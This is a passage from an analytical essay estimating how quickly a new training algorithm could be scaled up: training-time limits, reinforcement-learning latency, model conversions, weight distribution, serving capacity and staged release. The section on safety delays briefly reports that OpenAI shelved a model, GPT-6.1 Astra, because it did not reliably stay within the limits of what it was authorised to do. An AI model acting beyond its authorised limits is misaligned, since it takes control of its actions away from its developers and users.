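Both thresholds are far above the compute used to train Grok 4, but they apply to runs of three months. They grow with the square of the duration, because a run twice as long can train a model with twice the weights on twice the data, which takes four times the compute. The threshold for good utilisation therefore falls from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for three months to about 2 × 10²⁷ for one month, 1.2 × 10²⁶ for a week and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for a day. A run of Grok 4's size would lose efficiency if it had to finish in a week, as would a run of GPT-4's size if it had to finish in a day.

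The same result also gives a minimum time per step. At the threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the model takes about 64 million steps in 90 days, or one every 0.12 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's equations give the same minimum for smaller models with the same number of layers. Multiplying 0.12 seconds by the number of steps gives the length of the shortest efficient run. The table lists this length for batches of 4 million tokens and for the larger batches from the square-root formula, which need 20% more data. The last column instead uses 4.3 milliseconds per step, with 4-million-token batches.

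| Training compute | Arithmetic alone, 1,000,000 accelerators | Shortest efficient run, 4-million-token batches | Shortest efficient run, larger batches | Latency wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 hours | 2.8 days | 12 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.6 days | 14 days | 1.2 days | 12 hours |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 132 days | 63 days | 2.6 days | 2.3 days |

All of these times are extrapolations, and they treat every run as a dense transformer trained on 20 tokens per weight. A million accelerators could not train a model of GPT-4's or Grok 4's size as fast as the simple formula predicts if the batches were small. Larger batches reduce the minimum time that batch size allows, and in the two bigger runs it falls below the time needed for the arithmetic. If the critical batch size stopped growing at 17 million tokens, as Merrill and colleagues' measurements might suggest, batch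 size would still allow the run of Grok 4's size to finish in about 3.4 days without losing efficiency, so the arithmetic would still set the length of the run. If the new algorithm could use only 400,000 tokens per batch, the same run would take 142 days.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their thresholds could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the threshold scales with the square of the training time, that is a factor of 3 to 10 in the duration. Epoch AI finds that batches growing with the square root of the data would raise the three-month threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models raise it to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s. If links between all the H100s in the cluster were as fast as those within a group of eight, the threshold for dense models would be 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Nvidia's GB200 systems partly achieve this by connecting 72 GPUs with fast links,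 but each chip also computes faster and so needs more data per second.

Meta's measured 20 seconds per step is well above the theoretical minimum of 0.12 seconds. Part of the gap comes from Meta's huge batches, and congestion, slow machines and links between buildings also add time on real networks. The theoretical minimum is a reason to doubt that very short runs are possible, but it isn't evidence that anyone could run 100,000 chips at eight steps a second.

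### Waiting for the results of attempts

Much of the training of current models is reinforcement learning. In each round, the algorithm has to wait until the model has finished its attempts and a program or another model has scored them. The minimum duration of this training is roughly

time = number of rounds × (length of an attempt + scoring + updating the weights)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes 60,000 tokens per attempt at 50 tokens a second, and that testing the resulting program takes ten minutes. Writing an attempt then takes 20 minutes and a full round takes 30, so 1,000 rounds last about 21 days. More accelerators allow more attempts at once, which makes each update more accurate, but they do not shorten the test.

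Reinforcement learning can use many attempts in parallel. McCandlish and colleagues report that OpenAI trained its Dota 2 player on tens of thousands of simultaneous games, with over a million game moments in each batch. They expected complex tasks of this kind to have large critical batch sizes, because the games contain chance events and it is hard to tell which of many actions led to a win. A large data centre could therefore put its hardware to use running parallel attempts, but it couldn't shorten each round much.

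One way to save time is to have each group of chips work on fewer answers at once, so that it writes each answer faster. This is normally wasteful but makes sense when chips are plentiful and time is short. In the example, writing 200 tokens a second would cut the attempt to 5 minutes and the 1,000 rounds to about 10 days. The tests would then take up two thirds of the time.

Developers can also update the weights without waiting for every attempt to finish. If they update every three minutes using the attempts that have just finished, 1,000 updates take about 50 hours. But each 30-minute attempt then comes from a model that is about ten updates old. Some algorithms can learn from slightly outdated attempts, while others become unstable, so developers would have to test how a new one behaves.

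Slow environments are harder to work around. If each round had to wait a day for a laboratory experiment, 1,000 rounds would take almost three years, so developers would use simulations, records of old experiments or fewer rounds. Software tasks can also be slow if they involve building large programs or waiting for websites. They need many ordinary processors, which a site designed for accelerators may lack.

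The total amount of computation can be a poor predictor of how long this kind of training takes. If a brain-like algorithm needs as little compute as the researcher Steven Byrnes expects, the pace of its environment could affect the training time more than the number of chips does.

### Why developers train for months

Under these limits, a run of GPT-4's size could take less than three months on today's largest sites. Developers choose long runs because training for longer on the same site produces a stronger model. At 35% utilisation, a site with one gigawatt of IT power does 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, about six times the compute used to train Grok 4. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their transformers, training for 90 days instead of 9 cuts the excess loss by 19%.

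Training runs have become longer. The original transformer of 2017 took 12 hours to train on 8 GPUs, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took about two months on about 16,000. Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models have lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. For medium-sized models, however, Lockwood observes that developers now prefer runs of hours or days.

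Training runs rarely exceed six months, because chips and methods improve in the meantime and the finished model may already be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that extending a run beyond about nine months is not worthwhile, and expects training runs for leading models to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

A simple model can explain such a limit. Suppose a run has to finish on a certain date and uses the best methods available when it starts. Starting earlier gives it more time but worse methods. If methods improve by a factor of e (about 2.7) every τ months, a run of t months is worth t × e^(−t/τ), which is greatest when t equals τ. An optimum of nine months therefore corresponds to methods improving by about 3.8× a year.

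In a hardware overhang, the chips stay the same, but a newly discovered algorithm would probably improve quickly at first because nobody would have tuned it yet. If its efficiency doubled every month, the best run length would be about six weeks. Competition would favour even shorter runs, since a developer could release a first model and begin training a better one straight away.

The developer may be able to do both a short run and a long one. In the series of tests described earlier, the last test before the main run took nine days on the whole site. On a million accelerators, nine days at 35% utilisation is 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Grok 4's entire training. This is again an extrapolation, and stalls would lengthen the test to between 16 and 47 days. But if the algorithm is much better than today's, the final test could produce the most capable model in the world before the main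 run begins.

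## Converting existing models and distributing new weights

Some new algorithms don't need a full training run, because developers can apply them to a model they already have. These algorithms come closest to being scaled up within hours. Some change only the inference code and leave the weights as they are. Others change post-training, the shorter training that follows the long main run, and adjust the existing weights. Developers can also replace part of a trained model's architecture, then train the model a little longer so that the old weights adapt to the new part.

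### Changes to inference code only

Many such changes concern attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate each token to the ones before it. In ordinary (dense) attention, the model compares every token with all earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention skips most of these comparisons.

*Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) adds sparse attention to a model with 4 billion weights without training it. Across five tests, three scores fell (from 100 to 98, 99 to 94 and 96 to 93), one stayed at 100, and one rose from 0.381 to 0.405. When the researchers also trained the model to fit its new attention, its predictions came much closer to the original model's, but its test results did not improve.

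Other shortcuts fail badly. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a test that limited half the layers of a smaller model to the latest 4,096 tokens. When restricted and normal layers alternated, the score on a benchmark of 128,000-token texts fell from 75 to 6.5. When the team instead searched for the layers that could best tolerate the restriction, the score was 54.

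Speculative decoding is safer because it can leave the answers unchanged. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes about as long as generating one token. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving software SGLang, tested this on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The speed for a single user rose from about 113 to 423 tokens a second. The draft model needs training, but it is small, and its training can start after the main model is finished, as it did for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

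If the code is ready, a developer could probably deploy a change like this within a day. But the change mostly makes the same model cheaper or faster to run. It makes the model more capable only to the extent that the model can think for longer at the same cost.

### New methods for post-training

A better post-training algorithm can add abilities without a new base model. OpenAI, for example, built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. Post-training runs can be short even for very large models. LMSYS trained Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning for 12 hours, and the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. The run used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

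The result shows that the software works, but it is weak evidence of new ability. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports a score of about 80% on the same competition for a model with only 1.6 billion active weights. Kimi K3's starting score was probably so low because of the test conditions, such as a limit on answer length.

Extensive post-training takes longer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on tasks from more than 1,800 simulated environments. Post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. For a developer whose pretraining run takes 90 days, the same share would take at least nine days on the same machines, and longer if the chips are often idle until the model's attempts finish.

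### How DeepSeek gave a finished model sparse attention

DeepSeek first trained models with sparse attention from scratch. In February 2025 its researchers Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, estimated that attention takes up 70–80% of the time needed to produce a token when the text is 64,000 tokens long. Their replacement has three parts:

- A compressed view of the whole text, with one summary for each overlapping block of 32 tokens.
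- A selection of 16 blocks of 64 tokens, chosen mainly by how well their summaries match the current token, which the model reads in full.
- A window containing the latest 512 tokens.

The model learns how much weight to give each part. At 65,536 tokens, it loads only as much data as dense attention would for 5,632 tokens, which should make attention about 11.6 times as fast when the model generates text.

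The team trained two models with 27 billion weights, one with sparse attention and one with dense attention, on 270 billion tokens each. The sparse model did slightly better on average, with scores of 0.456 against 0.443 on general tests and 0.469 against 0.437 on long texts.

Yuan and colleagues argued against adding sparsity to a finished model, because cutting the weaker connections damages a model that has learned to use them. They cited a finding that the strongest 20% of connections carry only about 70% of the total attention. In a smaller test, they started with dense attention and switched to a simple sparse method after 1,000 steps, which gave a higher loss than their own design.

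Seven months later, DeepSeek (2025) converted a finished model anyway, turning V3.1-Terminus into V3.2-Exp, which it released on 29 September. The new method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), selects individual tokens, an approach Yuan and colleagues had criticised as slow on GPUs. It also trains its selector with a separate objective, which had done poorly in their tests.

The selector, called the lightning indexer, gives every earlier token s a score for its relevance to the current token t:

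I(t,s) = Σ_j w(t,j) × max(0, q(t,j) · k(s))

Here k(s) is a short list of numbers describing the earlier token, and each q(t,j) describes a kind of information that might be relevant to the current token. Their product is large when the two match. The weights w(t,j) set how much each match counts towards the earlier token's score. The model then applies its normal attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is one in 64 at the end of a text of 131,072 tokens.

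DeepSeek introduced the indexer in two stages:

1. In the warm-up, the model kept its dense attention and all its old weights stayed fixed. Only the indexer learned, by imitating how the old model distributed its attention. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.
2. In the sparse stage, the model used only the selected tokens, and all its weights could adapt. This took 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens.

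The conversion needed relatively little training because the old model could already identify which tokens mattered, and the indexer only had to learn to find them with less computation. The 943.7 billion tokens are about 3% of the number DeepSeek later used to pretrain its V4-Pro model.

DeepSeek then gave V3.2-Exp the same post-training as its predecessor, so the scores can be compared directly. The Decoder lists them, including these:

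| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| SWE Verified (programming) | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 38.5 | 40.1 |

DeepSeek attributes most of the small losses to shorter answers. In an independent test on long texts, the new model scored four points higher than the old one.

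At 128,000 tokens, the cost of reading a token fell by a factor of about 3.5 and the cost of writing one by a factor of 6 to 7. Both factors are much less than 64 because the rest of the model needs as much computation as before and the indexer still has to score every earlier token. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that the indexer's computation therefore grows with the square of the text's length and becomes a significant part of the total in long texts. DeepSeek cut its prices by 50–75%.

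The two stages total 16,000 steps, which would take 9 hours at 2 seconds per step, or almost 4 days at the 20 seconds that Meta measured on its large cluster. The shorter time looks feasible without a huge site. If the model had 49 billion active weights, as V4-Pro does, the two stages would require about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, not counting attention. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 of the accelerators assumed in the training estimates could finish in about 9 hours. Attention over such long texts would add to that time, and post-training comes afterwards.

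A second developer, Zhipu AI, needed even less training to adopt DSA. It used 20 billion tokens in the sparse stage for GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights. GLM-5's scores on long texts stayed close to those of the dense version, and the two versions performed equally well after the same fine-tuning. In a trial on a smaller model, the warm-up alone kept most of the quality, though the score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79 to 71. After joint training on 150 billion tokens, the gap was 0.35 points.

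### Converting a transformer by distillation

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. DeepSeek used it to train the indexer, and researchers also use it to replace attention with a fundamentally different mechanism.

*Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) starts with finished transformers of 7 to 8 billion weights, including Meta's Llama 3. It replaces their attention with a mixture of a sliding window and linear attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of separate notes on every token, so the cost of a new token does not rise as the text grows. The conversion has two steps:

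1. The new attention layers learn to reproduce the outputs of the old ones, using about 25 million tokens.
2. The whole model then trains on ordinary text with LoRA, for one to five rounds of about 25 million tokens each.

The total is at most 150 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 6 hours on a single H100 at 35% utilisation.

A conversion that uses so little compute can look better than it is. The training texts were only 1,024 tokens long, so the model could learn little from them about long documents, where linear attention saves the most. A converted model can also rely on its sliding window and make little use of the linear part. To prevent this, the researchers fixed the contribution of each part at one half.

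*Attention to Mamba* (2026) uses two-stage distillation to turn transformers into Mamba models, which lack standard attention. This is possible because both designs alternate between layers that mix information among tokens and layers that process each token separately.

Conversions of larger models have used far more data. *Every Attention Matters* describes two models that had already trained on 20 trillion tokens. Their developers replaced most of the attention with linear attention, then trained one model on 600 billion more tokens and the other on a trillion more. The converted models recovered more than 98% of the original performance in most categories, with small losses in reasoning and professional knowledge.

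Zhipu AI was less satisfied with such methods. After 190 billion tokens of further training, its model with alternating sliding windows scored 45 on the 128,000-token benchmark, compared with 75 for the original. The version with carefully selected layers reached 70, and the better of two versions with linear attention reached 67. A fixed-size summary leaves things out, so a model that uses one can lose a detail it later needs. DSA keeps every token available and only has to select the relevant ones.

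An existing model can even be converted to generate text in a different way. *dQwen3.5* (2026) turns models that generate one token at a time into text diffusion models, which work on whole passages. Training on 50 billion tokens was enough. When training continued to 100 billion, the 9-billion-weight model got worse on six of seven tests.

*ET* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) converts image models without using gradient training for the conversion itself. It keeps the old weights and calculates the settings of the new attention layers that best reproduce the old layers' outputs. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this took 0.73 GPU-hours, and the converted model was 1.39 times as fast with no loss on the main test. Another image generator, DiT-XL/2, lost quality in the conversion and recovered most of it with 250 steps of gradient training. We should not expect a trillion-weight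 language model to convert as easily, but these results show how little computation a conversion can need when the old model already does the job well.

### Algorithms that need a new model

These conversions preserve what a model has already learned. A hardware overhang is more likely to involve an algorithm that learns much more from the same compute, and a model must be trained with that algorithm to benefit.

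A developer could still continue training an old model with the new algorithm. Suppose the new algorithm has a compute-equivalent gain of ten, and the developer uses 10% of the original compute for further training. If the contributions of the two algorithms added up, the result would match a model trained with the old algorithm on twice the original compute. Training from scratch with the same 10% would only match the old model. But if the developer used as much compute as the original run, continuing would be equivalent to 11 times the original compute and starting from scratch to 10 times, so the old weights would hardly matter. Assuming that the contributions add up is also optimistic, since weights shaped by one algorithm may be a poor starting point for another.

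Some algorithms couldn't use the old weights at all, because their designs would have no layers that correspond to the old ones. The new model would have to start training from random weights, though the old model could still generate training examples or score answers. A brain-like algorithm that learns from its own experience would probably have to start this way. So would a design with a very different number or size of layers, unless someone found a way to translate the weights.

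DeepSeek's next models show when developers train a new model instead of converting an existing one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines two new kinds of compressed attention with new connections between layers and the Muon update method. Although DeepSeek had a proven way to convert attention, it trained the two V4 models from scratch on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. It still reused part of the earlier approach, training the smaller model with dense attention for the first trillion tokens and introducing sparse attention only when the training texts reached 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek changed the architecture again for V4.1-Flash and pretrained that model separately.

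### Sending the weights to thousands of machines

Once training ends, the weights have to reach the machines that will use them. A model with a trillion weights in 16-bit format takes up 2 terabytes. The time for one copy depends on the connection:

| Connection | Speed | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight links of 50 gigabytes a second into one server | 400 gigabytes a second | 5 seconds |
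| A line of 100 gigabits a second between sites | 12.5 gigabytes a second | 2.7 minutes |
| A line limited to 1 gigabit a second | 0.125 gigabytes a second | 4.4 hours |

A site with a gigawatt of IT power has about 58,000 servers of eight accelerators each. If one server sent the weights to all the others in turn, this would take more than three days. But every server that has a copy can pass it on, so the number of copies doubles every five seconds and all the servers have one after 16 rounds, or 80 seconds. Servers can also forward each piece of the file as soon as it arrives, which in principle brings the total close to the time needed to send a single copy. A million accelerators would need only one more round of doubling, though this is an extrapolation and congestion would slow the transfer.

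Published measurements are in the same range. Moonshot AI's *Checkpoint Engine*, a program for updating weights on machines already running a model, takes about 20 seconds to update the trillion-weight Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs. vLLM (2026), a project that develops widely used serving software, moved the same model in 16-bit format in 7.53 seconds on 48 servers with eight H100s each. Its method prepares one part of the weights while sending another.

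Developers have made these transfers fast because reinforcement learning requires sending new weights, after every update, to the machines that produce the model's attempts. The quick methods replace weights in a program that is already running, so they work best when the architecture stays the same. A new architecture requires new software on every machine and a restart, which takes minutes if the software is ready.

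### What the serving software has to support

A new architecture can break assumptions in the software that runs finished models. As a transformer generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it does not have to process the whole text again. These results make up the KV cache, which serving software usually divides into blocks of equal size. In DeepSeek-V4, some layers compress every 4 tokens into one cache entry, others compress every 128, and all of them also keep recent tokens uncompressed. The usual block system could not handle this mixture, so DeepSeek designed a separate memory area for the recent tokens and a new layout for the rest, and adapted its attention kernels to match.

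Linear attention causes a different problem. Its running summary changes with every token, so any rounding error carries over to the next. *Every Attention Matters* reports that storing the summary in 16-bit format made the model behave differently in use than in training, so the developers switched to 32 bits. The paper also warns that small differences between training and serving software can add up. In extreme cases, one program gave a token a probability of 0 and the other gave it 1. A well-trained model could therefore perform badly when served, and the training loss would not show it.

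Engineers can do most of this work before training ends, as long as the architecture stays fixed. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, vLLM offered working software the same day, including kernels and a way to reuse the model's running summaries between requests (*Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). A small or early model with the same architecture is enough to prepare with. In *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, Raschka thinks DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp so that other companies' serving software would be ready for V3.2 two months later.

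### How many copies a site could run

The number of copies a site can run at once is

copies = number of accelerators × tokens per second per accelerator / tokens per second per copy

LMSYS reached 2,808 tokens a second per GPU with Kimi K3. If each copy generates 50 tokens a second, one GPU can support about 56 copies. This assumes that all 2,808 are output tokens, although the figure may include tokens that the model reads.

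Memory limits could considerably reduce the number of copies. Eight Nvidia B300s, the smallest group of Nvidia chips that vLLM recommends for the model, have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. In 4-bit format, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. The remaining memory has to hold the notes for all 449 copies in the group, so each copy gets less than 2 gigabytes. If a copy working on a long task needs ten times as much, the group can run only a tenth as many.

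At the other extreme, a developer could run only one copy on each group so that it runs as fast as possible. The table assumes that it takes eight GPUs to reach the 423 tokens a second that LMSYS measured for one user.

| Way of running the model | Speed of each copy | Copies on one gigawatt (465,000 accelerators) | Copies on 1,000,000 accelerators (extrapolation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies with short texts | 50 tokens a second | 26 million | 56 million |
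| Long texts, a tenth as many | 50 tokens a second | 2.6 million | 5.6 million |
| One copy per eight accelerators | 423 tokens a second | 58,000 | 125,000 |

All these figures assume that every chip at the site performs like those in the tests and does nothing else. A model with twice as many active weights would allow roughly half as many copies, and one that needed a different kind of computation could need much more computing time. Even the lowest figure is large compared with the staff of any AI company. A successful conversion can also raise the number of copies within days. On long texts, the reduction DeepSeek measured in the cost of generating text would let the same site run up to six or seven times as many copies, if it had enough memory.

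### Evaluation, security and staged access

The technical part of rollout can take minutes, but developers may hold a finished model back much longer. They have to find out what it can do, whether it follows instructions reliably and whether criminals could use it. Some of this testing can start during training, on saved checkpoints. Developers still have to test the final weights, because post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

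DeepSeek's release of V3.2-Exp was about as fast as possible. The announcement, the app, the programming interface and the downloadable weights all appeared together. DeepSeek kept the old model available until 15 October so that customers could compare the two. The new model was no more capable than the old one, so there was little new danger to test for. A developer can't recall published weights once other people have downloaded them.

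OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more slowly. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability in the unreleased model. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating on 1 September. Two days later the company began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said paying users would get access over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

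The rollout started 27 days after the first warning, a gap about as long as some of the technical stages. This is only a rough measure of the delay that safety caused, because OpenAI may also have used the time to improve the model.

Safety problems can also delay a release indefinitely. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says it did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. More chips would not have helped, because the company first had to work out how to correct the behaviour. A model trained with an unfamiliar algorithm seems more likely to have such problems, since the developer's usual safety methods may not work on it.

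Security concerns could also slow distribution. Someone could steal the weights from any machine that holds them, so a cautious developer would start with a few well-guarded servers. It might also limit how fast data can leave the site. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief would need more than four hours to copy 2 terabytes, which gives staff time to notice, but the developer's own transfers over that line would be just as slow.

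Most of these delays apply to public release. A developer can use a model internally as soon as the final weights exist, and often earlier, by using a mid-run checkpoint. The work on Astra that OpenAI paused in August took place about a month before any customer had access. The pause also shows that internal use can be subject to safety rules, though the company writes those rules itself and outsiders may not know whether it follows them. While a model stays in-house, it has no customers to serve, so the developer could use every copy the site can run for its own research.

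## How long earlier algorithms took to reach the largest models

Estimates of the separate stages can miss the time lost between them to doubts, failed ideas and waiting for the next planned model. Past algorithms offer a rough check on those estimates. Recent changes to the transformer took about four to nine months to go from publication to use in very large models. The transformer itself took almost three years to reach the scale of GPT-3, mostly for reasons that would not apply in a hardware overhang.

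### From the transformer to GPT-3

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017 as a system for translation. The larger of their two models trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A year later OpenAI released its first GPT, with 117 million weights. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion. GPT-3 came 35 months after the transformer and used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 14,000 times as much as the larger 2017 model.

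The design spread much faster than these dates suggest. By the end of 2018, the strongest language models from both OpenAI and Google were transformers. The rest of the time went on finding out that a model that simply predicts text keeps improving as it grows, and on getting the money and machines to take advantage of this. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019. In May 2020, the month GPT-3 appeared, Microsoft presented a machine with 10,000 GPUs that it had built for OpenAI. Eleven months after GPT-3, Huawei announced a model of similar size, with 200 billion weights, but trained on much less text.

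A million accelerators of the Colossus 2 type could do all of GPT-3's arithmetic in about six minutes, according to an extrapolation that ignores the minimum number of training steps. The 35 months are therefore a poor estimate of engineering time. They do include two rounds of testing at increasing scale, since GPT and GPT-2 each served as a test for the next model. OpenAI took 8 months to get from GPT to GPT-2 and another 15 months to reach GPT-3.

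### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion weights

In early 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small program that trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) reports that the program took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100s to reach a set loss. Volunteers competed to reach it faster and had cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025.

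Muon, the method for updating weights that works well with large batches, came out of this contest in late 2024. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that it sped up the record run by a factor of 1.35. They also used it to match the largest version of GPT-2 for $175 of computing.

Adam treats every weight separately, whereas Muon works on a layer's whole matrix of weights. An update to such a matrix combines many independent directions of change, and a few of them usually dominate. Muon makes their strengths nearly equal, so that the layer also learns from the weak ones. It does this by applying a formula five times, which turns each direction's strength s into

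3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A direction that starts at 1 and one that starts at 0.1 both end up near 0.7. The calculation needs only matrix multiplications and additions, which GPUs do quickly.

Moonshot AI then tried Muon on larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon's advantage shrank as the models and the amount of text grew. In a test, a model with 800 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, at first learned faster with Muon than with AdamW, the usual form of Adam. But some weights kept growing, and the team found values too large for 16-bit numbers to represent precisely. The team fixed this by adding weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and was already standard in AdamW.

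Another problem was that the size of Muon's updates varied between matrices. Its typical change to a weight is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the longer side of the matrix, so a matrix with a longer side of 16,384 gets changes a quarter as large as one with a longer side of 1,024. The team multiplied each update by 0.2√n, which makes the changes equally large in all matrices and about as large as AdamW's. Developers could then reuse learning rates they had already tuned for AdamW instead of searching for new ones.

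Muon also needed new code for dividing the work among chips. Adam updates each weight separately, so developers can split a matrix's weights and running averages across many chips. Muon needs the complete gradient matrix, so Liu and colleagues wrote code that gathers the pieces before each update. With all these changes, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9×. Moonshot published the method in February 2025 along with Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights trained on 5.7 trillion tokens.

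The next fault appeared when Moonshot tested plain Muon on a model with 53 billion weights. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the highest attention scores, which measure how well two tokens match, soon passed 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable and occasionally ruins a run. The known remedies were unsuitable because one limits the scores but lets the underlying numbers keep growing, and another does not work with the compressed form of attention Moonshot had chosen.

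The team's own remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each attention head (one of the parallel units that compare tokens) after every training step. If that score exceeds 100, as it did in only a few heads, the program shrinks the weights that produce it. In the simplest case, it would reduce a score of 400 to 100 by halving both of the weight matrices involved.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the loss never spiked. The highest scores hit the limit early and settled to normal values after about 30% of the run. K2 has 32 billion active weights, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least 350,000 times as much as eight H100s do in 45 minutes. NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct* (2025) gives the release date as 12 July 2025, seven to nine months after Muon's first success and five months after Moonlight.

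K2 ranked fifth among all models on a public leaderboard that month, so its quality was near the frontier, but Grok 4, released the same month, used more than 150 times as much compute. Even K2's training run was far smaller than one that would fill a huge site.

Other developers soon trained large models with Muon too. The blogger varunneal names Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 as one. It came out about two weeks after K2, so Zhipu must have started before K2's release, probably from the February paper. DeepSeek adopted Muon for its V4 models in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the models don't need QK-Clip because their attention mechanism keeps the numbers used to compute attention scores within bounds.

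Another mixture-of-experts model, described in *Motif 3* (2026), does use QK-Clip, but its developers wrote their own code for dividing the work among chips. They assign each matrix to a single chip, while in Moonshot's first version several chips repeated the same calculation. DeepSeek wrote another version, which places whole matrices on chips so that each chip has a similar load. Moonshot's publications therefore seem to have saved later developers more work in validating the algorithm than in porting it.

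### Two changes to the transformer in 2026

Moonshot's Attention Residuals lets each layer of a transformer select which earlier layers to draw on, instead of using the running total of all their results. GMT8 Press' *Kimi's release of technical report receives praise from Musk* (2026) reported on 17 March that this made training 1.25 times as efficient on a model with 48 billion weights. Four months later, on 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which uses the technique and has 58 times as many weights.

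*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts K3's active weights at 104 billion. The training run may have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4, but this guess assumes that Moonshot trained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro.

K3 combines several new techniques. One is Kimi Delta Attention, which needs less memory and computation for long texts. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that Moonshot had published this technique shortly before K3. K3 also uses a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately. Moonshot's announcement, Kimi (2026), claims that these and other changes, including better data, together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's.

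The four months between the paper and K3 understate how long the new technique took to reach a model of this size. Such a model needs weeks of pretraining and then post-training, so Moonshot had probably planned K3 around the technique before it published the paper.

DeepSeek changed the same part of the transformer differently. Hyper-connections, an idea from other researchers, replace the single running total with several parallel ones and mix them at every layer. If the mixing amplified the signal by 5% per layer, 60 layers would amplify it almost 19-fold. *mHC* (2025) describes unstable training with the original method in a model with 27 billion weights.

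DeepSeek's version allows no negative numbers in the mixing matrix and makes every row and column add up to 1, so mixing can only average the totals. In the 27-billion-weight test, training was stable and ended with a loss 0.021 below that of the ordinary design. DeepSeek published the method in December 2025 and within six months used it in V4-Pro, which has 59 times as many weights as the test model. Special kernels kept the extra time to 6.7% of a pipeline stage.

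### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and they learn to do this by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI did not publish o1's training method.

DeepSeek presented an early reasoning model in November 2024. It released R1, with its weights and a description of the method, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that R1 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active, and that it performed close to the frontier at release.

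DeepSeek had a head start. In February 2024 it had published the learning algorithm it later used for R1, called GRPO, and tested it on a model with 7 billion weights. GRPO has the model attempt the same problem many times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and a success earns 1 point, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

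DeepSeek later reported that reinforcement learning took 198 hours for a trial version, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours for R1, both on 512 chips. The two runs together took less than 12 days, or 9% of the time between the releases of o1 and R1. DeepSeek already had the base model, V3, which it released in December.

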